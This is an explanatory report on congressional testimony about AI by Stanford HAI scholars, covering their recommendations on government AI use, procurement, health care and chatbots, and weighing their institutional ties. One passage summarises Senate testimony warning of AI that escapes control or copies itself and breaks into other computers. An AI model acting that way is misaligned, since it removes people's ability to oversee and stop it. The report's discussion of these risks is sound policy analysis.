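# Congressional Testimony on AI by Stanford HAI Leaders and Scholars

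## Who from Stanford HAI has testified to Congress, and in what capacity?

Six scholars from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) made a total of eight appearances before committees of the US Congress between 2020 and November 2025 to give advice on AI. The best known are two from 2023 before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (HSGAC), which oversees federal agencies' operations and purchasing. Daniel Ho, a law professor, testified there in May, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, testified in September. Other hearings dealt with jobs, health care and chatbots.

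Stanford founded HAI in 2019. The institute does research across the university's disciplines and teaches policymakers. Stanford HAI's *Policy*, the web page on its work with policymakers, gives the institute's purpose as AI that augments human abilities and benefits society. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the handbook for its August 2026 course for congressional staff, lists James Landay as Denning Director, Li as founding director and Russell Wald as executive director. Landay studies how people interact with computers. Wald oversees research, education and outreach, and earlier managed government affairs at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

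HAI also wants Congress to support a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared public supply of computing power and data for researchers. It credits itself with leading the effort to create the NAIRR. Wald co-wrote a 2021 blueprint for it, and Li sat on the federal task force that planned it in 2021 and 2022.

### How a hearing works

The chair of a committee or subcommittee calls a hearing and picks its subject. The majority party's staff choose most of the witnesses, and the minority usually names at least one. Nobody can sign up to speak. For example, the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) announced that witnesses at a September 2025 health hearing would come "by invitation only". The official record from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023) shows that Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the committee in 2023, opened Li's hearing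 by calling it the third in a series he had convened.

Committee members get a briefing before they hear witnesses. Four days before a November 2025 hearing on chatbots, majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) sent the subcommittee a memo that named the witnesses and reviewed the risks at length. One passage listed four kinds of psychological harm, taken from an article by the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei, who was one of the three witnesses. So staff had read and used at least one witness's argument before she testified. Committees can invite people whose views they already know, and any claim that a hearing changed minds has to account for that.

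Witnesses file written testimony before giving a shorter version aloud. Jennifer King of HAI filed seven pages with fourteen footnotes for the chatbot hearing. The oral version usually lasts about five minutes, and members then take turns asking questions. Twelve senators attended Li's hearing. After a hearing, members can send further written questions, known as questions for the record, and the committee can print the answers with the transcript.

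Testimony is not binding, and the committee does not vote on it or have to reply to the witness. A recommendation becomes law only if members put it in a bill and both chambers pass it, and many hearings do not consider a specific bill. Griffith (2025), in *Chairman H. Morgan Griffith Opening Statement*, described the September 2025 House health subcommittee hearing as one of a series of "educational hearings".

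Ho and Li each testified as part of a panel. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023) lists five witnesses on Ho's panel: Ho, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, the chief data scientist of the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), a University of Tennessee administrator and a writer. The committee's *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2023) lists Li with another professor, a former company founder, a contracting specialist and the writer Michael Shellenberger. Neither list shows which party requested each witness.

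### The eight appearances

HAI has put all eight statements on its website. An early-2025 version of its collection, Stanford HAI's *Testimony*, contains those by Ho, Li, the economist Susan Athey and the health-law scholar Michelle Mello. Mello's second statement and those by Altman and King came later that year.

| Date | Witness | Post | Committee | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Susan Athey | Stanford economist | House Budget | AI and jobs |
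| May 16, 2023 | Daniel Ho | HAI associate director; head of RegLab | HSGAC (Senate) | Government use of AI |
| September 14, 2023 | Fei-Fei Li | HAI co-director | HSGAC (Senate) | Government purchasing of AI |
| December 6, 2023 | Daniel Ho | Head of RegLab | House Oversight, technology subcommittee | AI governance |
| 2024 | Michelle Mello | Stanford professor of law and health policy | Senate Finance | AI in health care |
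| September 3, 2025 | Michelle Mello | Stanford professor of law and health policy | House Energy and Commerce, health subcommittee | Adoption of AI in health care |
| October 9, 2025 | Russ Altman | Stanford professor of bioengineering | Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | Patient care and drug discovery |
| November 18, 2025 | Jennifer King | HAI privacy and data policy fellow | House Energy and Commerce, oversight subcommittee | Chatbots and privacy |

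RegLab is Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab, which works with government agencies. The date of Mello's House hearing comes from a staff memo by the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025). HAI's page, *Michelle M. Mello's Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee* (Mello, 2025), gives the date as one day earlier. The dates of Ho's second appearance and Altman's appearance come from HAI's pages, *Daniel E. Ho's Testimony Before the House Oversight and Accountability* (Ho, 2023) and *Russ Altman’s Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Committee* (Altman, 2025).

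Committees have not always identified these witnesses with HAI. HSGAC listed Li as co-director of the institute, and the House subcommittee listed King as one of its fellows. But HSGAC's witness list described Ho only as a professor at Stanford Law School. *E&C Convenes Hearing on Health Care/AI* (2025), the law firm Akin Gump's summary of Mello's House hearing, identifies her by her law school and medical school posts, not her HAI affiliation.

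Several other appearances look as if they belong in the table and do not:

- **Li before the House.** HAI's handbook records that Li has testified to both chambers. Her House appearance was in June 2018, before HAI existed. She spoke as co-founder of AI4ALL, an education nonprofit, while on a sabbatical from Stanford during which she was a vice president at Google and chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud.
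- **Erik Brynjolfsson on AI and jobs.** Brynjolfsson, an economist, is now an associate director of HAI, but testified to the House science committee in September 2019 as head of a research initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as reported in MIT IDE's *Erik Brynjolfsson Goes to Washington* (2019).
- **Ho in Sacramento.** HAI files one more statement by Ho alongside the others. Ho gave it to committees of the California Senate, which is a state legislature's chamber and no part of Congress.
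- **Rob Reich.** The handbook notes that Reich, a political theorist and HAI associate director, has testified before Congress, but gives neither date nor subject. HAI's early-2025 collection has nothing by Reich.

### Speaking in a "personal capacity"

In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, Ho (2023) listed several posts for the senators and then said, "I speak to you today in my personal capacity." King (2025) did the same two and a half years later, adding in her written testimony, *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, that her views represented her expertise "and not the views of my employer".

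Without the disclaimer, senators could have taken Ho's criticism of federal agencies as coming from the administration's own advisers. In May 2023 he belonged to the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a federal body that advises the White House, and was senior adviser on responsible AI to the Department of Labor, according to Stanford Law School's *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2023). Such disclaimers are also common among scholars at other institutions. In *Written statement*, Muro (2026) made a similar one to a Senate subcommittee about the Brookings Institution, the think tank where he works.

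The recommendations in these statements are those of the person who signed them, so two HAI scholars could give two committees opposite advice without contradicting the institute. HAI still publishes the statements among its policy papers, and its policy page features Ho's Senate appearance. The institute gains standing from testimony it has not formally adopted, and the witness gains some from the institute's name.

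### The Boot Camp for congressional staff

Testimony is the public part of HAI's dealings with Congress, but HAI probably gets more time with the people who draft bills at its Congressional Boot Camp on AI. This three-day course is held at Stanford each August for senior staff from both parties and both chambers. Twenty-five staff members attended the first, in August 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022). Wald, then HAI's policy director, said the course aimed to help policymakers understand the technology well enough to regulate it effectively.

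Topics at the August 10–12, 2026 course included data, chips, health care, energy, national security, law and AI agents. All six witnesses in the table except Athey taught at it, as did Brynjolfsson. The format suits a teacher far better than a hearing does. At the May 2023 HSGAC hearing, Ho was one of five witnesses, each with a few minutes for an opening statement. On the second afternoon of the 2026 course, he had an hour as the only speaker on the same subject, the use of AI in government.

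Industry leaders also spoke at the program. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology since 2026, spoke at the second night's dinner with Li and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state who now directs the Hoover Institution. The dinner's theme was "a new age of U.S.-led innovation". Earlier that day, a panel of Sarah Guo, Matt Perault and Andy Song discussed the role of business and what industry's lead in AI means for policy. HAI tells staff that they will hear from industry leaders, scholars and "civil society pioneers". The civil society speakers included Deborah Raji, who researches how to hold AI developers to account and is a fellow at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. She spoke on the governance panel, but no one from civil society had a slot comparable to Huang's.

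### Money, company ties and independence

HAI solicits gifts and runs programs for companies, and several people who teach its courses hold company posts, which the handbook discloses in their biographies. John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who spoke on the last evening in 2026, chairs the board of Alphabet, Google's parent. Rice, who sits on HAI's advisory council, is a director of the software company C3.ai. The electrical engineer Philip Wong advises the chip manufacturer TSMC as its chief scientist, and Sanmi Koyejo, who works on trustworthy machine learning, spends time at Google. The worry is that scholars who depend on the goodwill of AI companies may go easy on them in front of Congress, even without being asked.

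King's testimony is evidence against the crude version of that worry. She told the House subcommittee that Microsoft and Google were considering how to use data from chatbot conversations in their advertising businesses. She also cited a study she co-wrote of six American developers, all of which used customers' chats for training by default. A scholar under pressure to protect Google would be unlikely to say this. But King is only one of six witnesses, and this kind of influence would show up mostly in what people leave out.

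The university's own interest is more direct. In his December 2023 statement, Ho called for public funding of AI research, and Altman asked in his for public computing infrastructure for government and academic scientists. Landay, Li and Wald similarly argued in their 2026 welcome letter to congressional staff that American leadership in AI requires "sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem". Stanford is part of that ecosystem and would expect a share. In health care, Altman presented Stanford's hospital system as a model for vetting AI tools. Mello, who wants Congress to require such vetting, told the House subcommittee that she helps govern the tools at Stanford's own facilities, in remarks quoted in Stanford Health Policy's *Mello Addresses US House Panel on Advancing AI in Health Care*. These interests don't make the advice wrong, and people who have built a review process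 know more than most about what one needs. But a committee should discount a university's enthusiasm for university research about as much as it would a company's enthusiasm for its product.

World Labs, the company Li co-founded to build AI that understands three-dimensional space, started in 2024, so it cannot have influenced her September 2023 testimony to HSGAC. Her 2018 House testimony is the stronger case for a commercial interest, because she held her Google post at the time.

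Her position changed again in the autumn of 2026. On September 28, AMD announced that it would buy World Labs for $8.2 billion, according to Oreskovic's *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (2026). On October 21, the Hoover Institution's *Fei-Fei Li On Curiosity, Audacity, And The Quest For Artificial Intelligence* still introduced her as a Stanford professor and a founding director of HAI. AMD completed the purchase on November 16, and Li became an executive vice president and the company's chief scientist, reporting to chief executive Lisa Su, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). If Li returns to Congress to argue for a national research computing resource, she will do so as an officer of a potential supplier, because AMD sells the kind of processor that such a resource would have to buy.

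## What did Daniel Ho and Fei-Fei Li ask Congress to do in 2023?

Daniel Ho and Fei-Fei Li both asked Congress to build up the government's own ability to use, buy and study AI. Ho wanted senior officials in charge of it, more technical staff, better contracting and shared computing power. Li wanted much more public money for research, and she wanted agencies to demand more information from their suppliers. Neither asked for a new regulator of AI companies, and by December Ho was arguing against two senators' proposal to license large models.

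### Ho's case for AI in government

Peters (2023), in *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*, said the May hearing would consider how AI could improve public services and what could go wrong. Ho, of Stanford Law School, began with a successful pilot at the Social Security Administration, whose judges can hear more than half a million disability appeals a year. The agency used AI to group similar cases so that staff could work through them in succession and learn one complex area of law. Ho said this made staff faster and more accurate. According to a footnote in his written testimony, processing time fell by 12 percent, and appeals judges sent 7.5 percent fewer cases back to the agency's attorneys.

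Both figures are the agency's own. Ho took them from a 2020 report he co-wrote for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, and his testimony doesn't include the size of the pilot or the basis of the comparison. A drop in returned cases suggests better work, but it doesn't show that more claimants got the right decision. The example does support Ho's narrower point that the AI tools came out of investments in data and software that Social Security began in the 1990s. Most agencies had no such groundwork.

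### How Ho counted the missing AI plans

Ho told the senators that 88 percent of agencies had failed to submit required AI plans. He had calculated the figure with two Stanford law students, and the peer-reviewed version of their analysis came out that August. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) explains the method.

The plans were about regulating AI, not using it. Under a 2019 executive order, agencies with regulatory powers had until May 2021 to list the laws that let them regulate AI, the information they collected from the companies they oversaw, and any rules they were considering. The White House's guidance didn't name the agencies covered, so the researchers asked a member of the responsible committee. They got no answer and drew up their own list of 41: the cabinet-level departments and agencies, 19 independent regulators and the US Agency for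 International Development.

In October and November 2022, they searched for each agency's plan at the web address where it was supposed to be, through a general web search, on the agency's own site, and in the library at AI.gov. They found plans for five of the 41 agencies and none for the other 36, or 88 percent. The five plans varied in detail. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section, while the Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions.

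So the count of 41 agencies is an educated guess. Lawrence and colleagues wrote that these agencies were "likely subject" to the requirement, a qualification Ho left out in May. An agency might also have sent the White House a plan without posting it. But even if the order had covered only 20 of the 41 agencies, including all five that published plans, 75 percent would still have had no public plan. The Department of Transportation, which oversees self-driving cars, was among the agencies without one.

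Ho was more restrained about AI use case inventories, the lists that agencies must publish of how they use AI, calling the results "inconsistent". Of the 220 agencies and sub-agencies that Lawrence and colleagues checked, 168 appeared in no inventory. Some may have had nothing to list, since the rules didn't say whether an agency without AI had to file. Even among large parent agencies, 21 of 37 had published nothing. The Department of Housing and Urban Development published an inventory with no entries, although the 2020 report had identified AI in use there.

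Ho also complained about staffing. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, was ten months late with a forecast of how many AI workers each agency would need. He cited the AI Index, HAI's annual statistical report, which showed 65 percent of new AI PhDs going into industry, 28 percent into academia and less than 2 percent into government. He said one Stanford PhD student had given up on an agency because of its decades-old software and lack of advanced processors.

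Ho called the shortage of technical talent the biggest obstacle to the government's use and regulation of AI. His own study supports this less firmly, because Lawrence and colleagues also blamed vague instructions, which left agencies unsure whether a rule applied to them. Clearer instructions cost much less than new staff. Later evidence supports both explanations. According to Stanford HAI's January 2025 follow-up, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, 19 of the 24 major agencies met the deadline for posting a different kind of AI plan. Yet FedScoop, a trade publication, reported that in the second year of those plans agencies still named poor data, old infrastructure and a lack of talent as barriers.

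### Ho's four requests

Ho first asked Congress to empower a Chief AI Officer in each agency, and said the White House also needed the organization and staff to lead. His model was the Evidence Act, a bipartisan law that required agencies to appoint officials responsible for data and evaluation. NAIAC, the advisory committee he sat on, had made the same recommendation in its first annual report.

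Ho then asked for new routes into government for technical staff. These would build on the US Digital Service, which brings technologists into federal agencies, and on partnerships with companies and universities. His own RegLab already had such partnerships. He added that hiring wouldn't be enough if agencies gave specialists work that had little to do with their expertise.

Ho wanted agencies to train the staff who would use AI as well as the officials who bought it, and to use modular contracts more often. Under a modular contract, an agency buys a system in stages and can test one part before it pays for the next. William Roberts, a former head of acquisition at the Pentagon's AI center, told HSGAC in September that federal purchasing rules already allowed this but agencies underused it. Roberts said that contracting staff learn to plan a project in full before they ask for bids, and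 that this doesn't work for AI. If Roberts was right, meeting Ho's request depended more on training than on new law.

Finally, Ho asked Congress to invest in digital infrastructure, including the NAIRR. He argued that government data are more reliable and representative than the web pages on which companies train large models. He cited Landsat as a precedent. The government made the satellite program's images free to researchers in 2008, and one estimate put the benefits at $3 billion to $4 billion a year. Landsat is a good argument for opening up data but a weaker one for buying computing power, because any number of people can copy an image, while a processor that is running one researcher's job can't run another's.

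### What Ho added in December

By the time Ho testified to a House subcommittee on December 6, President Biden had signed an executive order that gave agencies about 150 tasks, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had drafted rules for their use of AI. Ho repeated his requests on leadership, talent and the NAIRR, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, *White House Policy on AI* (2024). He said under 1 percent of AI PhDs pursue public service; in May he had said under 2 percent. He asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up an AI Safety Institute.

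The biggest addition was a mandatory system for reporting harm done by AI, like those for medical devices and cybersecurity. Ho argued that the government couldn't tell real dangers from imagined ones because companies held most of the information. With reports of actual harm, it could write narrow rules and leave the rest of the industry alone. Reporting would work well for Ho's examples, wrongful loan denials and faulty self-driving cars, but less well for a rare disaster, because the first report would come too late.

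Ho also told the House members not to require licenses for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed such a requirement. Ho thought that licensing, if "done poorly", could leave a few companies in control, shut out the independent researchers who find safety problems, and widen the gap between what industry and government know. These are risks of a strict license that few developers can get. Ho's wording leaves room for a better design, but he didn't describe one.

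Ho also advised matching paperwork to risk. OMB's draft would have let people opt out of AI and have a human review their case. Ho pointed out that the Postal Service has used machines to read handwritten ZIP codes since 1965, and that an opt-out would mean hiring thousands of people to read digits. He added that humans make mistakes too, and that 44 percent of food assistance denials are wrong. That error rate is a reason to distrust the current process, but it isn't enough to conclude that AI would do better.

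Ho's first request, which he had been making since May, was for agencies to have Chief AI Officers. He hadn't settled whom they would report to, and a new post does little if its authority is unclear. During questioning, Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether an agency's Chief AI Officer should report to its chief information officer. Ho said it depended on that official's resources. Connolly wasn't satisfied. He recalled that Congress had once found about 250 people with the title of chief information officer in 24 agencies, and told Ho to think about it when he got back to Stanford.

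Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted the government not to intervene, and listed programming languages that private companies had invented without federal rules. Ho agreed that a thriving private sector mattered, but named radar, the internet and GPS as products of federally funded research. He used the exchange to argue for the NAIRR, agreeing with Burlison on licensing but not on spending.

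### Li on the government as a customer

Li told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in September that federal purchasing could shape AI in a "more immediate and direct way than any future regulation" from Congress. An agency can put conditions in its next contract without waiting for a new law or a long rulemaking. If a supplier has to document its system to win federal business, other customers can ask for the same documents. Peters said agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors, so such conditions could apply to many contracts.

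Li wanted vendors to disclose how their systems work, how they designed, collected and labeled their data, what risks the systems pose, and how the government could evaluate the systems against its own standards. In her spoken remarks, she added that tests should cover fairness and reliability in real conditions as well as accuracy. She had relevant experience, having created ImageNet, the image collection researchers used for years to measure progress in computer vision.

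Two other witnesses gave examples of why evaluation is the hard part. Devaki Raj, whose company CrowdAI sold software to the military, described a model built to spot remote airstrips used by drug traffickers. According to HSGAC's transcript, it found every airstrip but flagged so many dirt roads that analysts couldn't use it. Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon University had seen police departments buy software meant to predict which officers would use unjustified force. Their contracts required the system to stay online and let people log in, but not to reduce shootings. A vendor could meet all of Li's disclosure requirements and still sell either product, unless the agency had worked out what it wanted the software to do.

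Peters asked Li how agencies should judge whether an AI system was explainable. She said most people can't explain how Tylenol works, but they trust it because they trust the process by which the government regulates it. People trust a map app for a different reason: it offers several routes and lets the driver choose. She concluded that the right kind of explanation depends on the use. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, then asked the panel for a concise definition of "responsible" AI, and a long pause followed. Li said there was no single answer and that bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration should help set the standard in their own fields, which is sensible but not specific enough to use as contract language.

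Lankford also attacked putting an AI official in every agency, which Ho had requested and Peters had put in a bill. He said such an official's job would be to increase the use of AI, like a "screwdriver representative" who looks for more uses for screwdrivers. Li had praised Peters's bill in her statement, but she didn't defend this part of it. She said that knowledge of AI was everyone's responsibility, "not just one person", and mentioned the training that Stanford HAI was providing to officials under the AI Training Act. More training doesn't address Lankford's worry about incentives, but an AI official whose duties include stopping bad projects would.

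### The "moonshot" and the 32 breakthroughs

Besides better purchasing, Li called for a national "moonshot", with more public research money, national laboratories working on the hardest problems, and passage of the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR in law. She had told President Biden in June that the country wasn't ready. She argued that only a few companies could afford the computing power and data for the most advanced systems, so universities were losing the ability to train the people the government would need to write rules and check purchases.

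To show the imbalance, Li wrote in her testimony that only three of the previous year's "32 significant industry breakthroughs" came from academia, and none from government laboratories. This misstates her source, her own institute's 2023 AI Index, which counted 32 significant machine learning models from industry and, separately, three from academia. The error hardly changes the proportion, which is about 9 percent whether it is three out of 32 or three out of 35. She also said that nearly half of all federal agencies had experimented with AI. Ho, using the same 2020 report, had correctly limited that claim to the 142 largest agencies.

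Calling these models "breakthroughs" is a bigger problem, because a count of finished models favors whoever can pay to train them and leaves out the ideas and data behind them. ImageNet, which came out of a university, wouldn't have counted because it is a dataset. The figures support Li's point about who can afford to build large systems, and the gap has persisted. According to the 2025 edition of the Index, industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024, up from about 60 percent the year before.

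### Due process and censorship

Richard Eppink, the American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who testified alongside Ho in May, didn't think the government's main problem was a lack of skill. He had represented Idaho adults with developmental disabilities after the state used a formula to set their Medicaid budgets. In 2016 a federal court found that the system violated their right to due process, a fair chance to understand and challenge a decision. Better staff and contracts might make the formula more accurate, but they wouldn't by themselves give anyone a way to contest it.

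The same issue came up in September, when Blumenthal described insurers using AI to deny claims under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health program for older Americans. He asked the five witnesses whether companies should have to disclose when AI was involved in a decision, and all agreed. Ghani said people also needed recourse, as they have when a bank denies them a loan and must give its reasons. Li, who cares for two chronically ill parents, said she had spent hours on the phone over denied claims. She supported disclosure as one part of a broader approach, and later suggested that language models could speed up claims handling.

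Republicans were more worried about surveillance and censorship. At the May hearing Rand Paul, the committee's senior Republican, said agencies had long used AI to secretly monitor Americans, according to Sawlani, who covered the hearing for a software industry association. Jacob Siegel, a witness that day, had argued in the magazine *Tablet* that officials were using the fight against disinformation as a cover for controlling speech. In September Paul introduced the writer Michael Shellenberger, who told the senators that the danger was the people who controlled AI, not the technology. Shellenberger wanted much stricter oversight of federally funded content moderation tools, and wanted users to control what they saw.

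Hawley spent all his time questioning Shellenberger and asked Li nothing. Paul made the clearest objection to the other witnesses' approach when he asked how contracts and transparency could keep AI in check if the two parties couldn't agree on what the First Amendment forbids. He relied on an appeals court ruling from the week before that officials had probably coerced social media companies. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. Paul's question still applies, because Ho and Li both wanted to make agencies more capable, which is only an improvement if the agencies' aims are legitimate.

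### "Wild claims" about catastrophe

Li opened her September statement by saying that senators were hearing "wild claims," some that AI would fix all of humanity's problems and others that it would end the world through a biological or nuclear catastrophe. She compared these claims to science fiction and said she wanted to demystify them. Her own examples of harm were credit scores that are less accurate for low-income minority borrowers and threats to the privacy of medical data.

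Seven weeks earlier, three AI experts had given another Senate panel a very different account. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of that July hearing, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, divided the risks into short-term ones such as bias, medium-term misuse of AI in science, and long-term threats from autonomous systems. He concentrated on the misuse of AI in biology, which Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, and Amodei thought AI might be able to supply it within two to three years.

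Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the same hearing that AI as capable as humans could be years away rather than centuries, and that nobody yet knew how to make such a system reliably do what people intended. He asked for research into defenses against AI that escapes control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He wanted a mandatory off switch for any system that copied itself or broke into other computers.

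Li didn't respond to any of these arguments. Amodei's was the hardest to dismiss as science fiction, because it was a specific forecast, based on tests, about people misusing AI rather than machines taking over. But Anthropic hadn't published the details, so senators had to trust a company with a stake in the rules. In December, Ho did explain why he put other dangers first. He called the idea that ChatGPT might help someone make a bioweapon one of the "more speculative risks", and contrasted it with harms that were already happening. He also thought fear of powerful models was driving the push for licensing. At the same hearing, Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard was asked whether fears of artificial general intelligence were well-founded and answered "In short, no". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, disagreed with both of them. He cited forecasts that AI able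 to do anything a human can might arrive as soon as 2026, and worried that standards would be out of date almost as soon as agencies wrote them.

Li's position later shifted. In August 2024 she opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, arguing that it would hurt universities and open-source developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month and asked Li and others for advice. At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, she still called for policy based on science, not science fiction.

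But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Li led with Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned of "potentially irreversible harms" when it came out that June. It said that evidence of AI contributing to biological and nuclear weapons risks, and to loss of control, had grown even since the March draft. It recommended more transparency from developers, whistleblower protections and testing by outsiders. It also backed a system for reporting harmful incidents, which Ho had urged on the House 18 months earlier.

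## What did other HAI witnesses advise on jobs, health care and chatbots, and what came of it?

Susan Athey asked Congress to help workers change jobs and to pay for research into AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. Michelle Mello and Russ Altman wanted hospitals to vet AI tools before using them on patients. Jennifer King wanted chatbot companies to train on less of what their customers tell them. A House committee quoted Athey at length two months after she testified. Several government steps on health care and chatbots resemble the witnesses' advice but came before the hearings, so the testimony can't have caused them.

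### Athey on jobs

Athey (2020) told the House Budget Committee in *Written Testimony* that most AI of the past 15 years was "automation on steroids". She expected workers to change jobs and retrain more often, and thought a shortage of workers was more likely than a surplus because the population was aging. One of her examples was bank tellers, whose numbers fell from 600,000 in 2010 to about 442,000 in 2019. She attributed most of the recent automation to ordinary software and digital records, not advances in AI.

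Her main worry was that companies may invest too much in replacing workers and too little in tools that help them, because a company gains when it cuts its wage bill but doesn't bear the wider social cost. She wanted more money for research on such tools, which HAI was trying to prioritize. She also wanted the government to study online training programs and expand those that worked. According to VentureBeat's *Congress probes how AI will impact U.S. economic recovery*, she said the United States hadn't done a great job of helping workers displaced by automation.

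The economist Daron Acemoglu was gloomier, telling the same hearing that the country already had "excessive automation", which raised neither productivity nor wages (Acemoglu, 2020, *Written Testimony*). He also wanted to change a tax code that taxes labor at more than 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent. If he was right about taxes, research grants would achieve little by themselves, because employers would still save money by replacing people.

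Athey's description of generative AI as mimicking patterns without thinking or reasoning has aged badly, since by 2026 AI agents were writing software and proving new theorems. Her point about incentives has held up better. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues used payroll data to study jobs highly exposed to AI. They found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25, while employment among older workers in the same jobs held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI does the work instead of assisting with it. But retraining helps people who have lost a job more than those who can't get a first one.

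In November 2020 the House Budget Committee's Democratic majority published a report on the hearing, *With Smart Federal Policies and Investments, Artificial Intelligence Can Transform Our Economy* (2020). The majority's staff quoted Athey on job transitions, government services and the risks of AI, and credited her and Acemoglu with stressing research on AI that helps workers. This is clear evidence that the committee used her testimony, though the report is not binding.

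Congress approved about $65 billion for broadband in 2021, which served Athey's aim of wider digital access, but the House had passed a larger broadband plan before she testified. Congress reduced help for displaced workers in July 2022, when it let Trade Adjustment Assistance, which retrained people who had lost jobs to foreign competition, lapse for new applicants.

### Mello on trust in medical AI

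In *Supportive Structures for Healthcare AI Innovation and Adoption*, Mello (2025) argued that American health care has plenty of AI inventions but is slow to use them, and blamed a "foundational trust deficit", a phrase from an opinion article published six days before the House hearing. Developers don't have to disclose any particular information when they sell a tool, and their licenses can disclaim liability. Most hospitals do little vetting, because it takes work and the law doesn't require it. Doctors know they usually get the blame when a patient is hurt, so they hesitate to use the tools.

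Mello also cited surveys in which 60 percent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and only a third trusted health care organizations to use it responsibly. She said this was why hospitals mostly used AI for administrative work, such as taking notes during visits, rather than adopting the tools that might save the most lives.

These figures are good evidence that trust is low, but weaker evidence that this is why hospitals have been slow to adopt AI. The 60 percent figure was more than two years old, and patients don't choose a hospital's software. Money could also be the reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), the Senate Finance Committee's record of a February 2024 hearing, Peter Shen of the equipment maker Siemens Healthineers blamed unpredictable Medicare payments for slow adoption. Shen's company sells such tools, but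 his point had some independent support. At Mello's House hearing, Representative Nanette Barragán said that Medicare and Medicaid's administrators would pay for fewer than 10 of the nearly 600 AI applications the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, according to AMCP's *Legislative Update* (2025), notes by an association of managed care pharmacists.

Mello didn't ignore money, and made it one of her four requests:

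- **Governance and disclosure.** Hospitals and insurers would have to show that they vet AI tools before use and monitor them afterwards. Developers would have to disclose how they built and tested each tool and where it performs badly.
- **Independent research.** Federal agencies would fund studies of how tools perform in ordinary practice, so that smaller hospitals could learn what large ones already know.
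- **Payment.** Medicare and Medicaid would help cover the cost of using AI tools and monitoring them, since many save hospitals no money.
- **A revised FDA statute.** Congress would update a law from the 1970s that leaves most health care AI outside the agency's reach, yet puts needless burdens on some developers.

The first request would work much like the rules for medical research on people, which require institutions that receive federal research money to have a board that reviews the ethics of each study. Mello wanted Congress to use Medicare, Medicaid and the veterans' health system as similar leverage over hospitals.

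She used note-taking software to show why hospitals also need information from developers. Hospitals usually tell clinicians to check the AI's drafts, but clinicians are short of time, which is why hospitals buy the software. If the developer disclosed that the tool made more errors when a patient brought a companion or discussed more than two problems, the hospital could tell staff to check those notes more carefully.

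### What Mello had told the Senate

Mello (2024), in *Facilitating Responsible Governance of Healthcare AI Tools*, had already asked the Senate Finance Committee for vetting and disclosure rules. She also wanted clearer rules for insurers, explicit powers for federal agencies, and funding for "AI assurance labs", which would develop standards and evaluate tools for hospitals that couldn't do so themselves. She warned Congress not to put detailed standards in a statute, because nobody knew what the best ones would be two years later. By 2025 she had replaced the labs on her list of requests with payment and research.

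Mello's Senate testimony was strongest on what human review of an AI's decision means in practice. Some Medicare Advantage insurers had used an algorithm from NaviHealth to help decide how much care older patients should get after leaving the hospital. Staff officially made the final decision, but Mello said they had little freedom to overrule the software. When Senator Catherine Cortez Masto asked if human review was enough, Mello described another insurer whose reviewers spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. That insurer's algorithm didn't use AI, which suggests the problem lies in how insurers organize the work.

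### Would vetting slow adoption?

At the House hearing, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the full committee, asked two company executives rather than Mello how to give more patients the benefits of AI without overregulating it. Andrew Toy of the insurer Clover Health answered that a human reviewer was itself an important guardrail. In the Senate a year earlier, Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, had gone further, saying that the danger of AI was "central control". He wanted many systems to compete and doctors to be free to use their own judgment.

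The practical objection to Mello's plan is that vetting takes staff, and a small hospital might give up on AI rather than set up a committee. Mello answered it best when Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked whether government oversight would help with trust. According to AMCP, she said that requiring hospitals to govern their own AI mattered most, because hospitals know their patients and what can go wrong. She added that government couldn't build trust alone but could provide incentives. She told another member that AI still needed other oversight even with a human in the loop.

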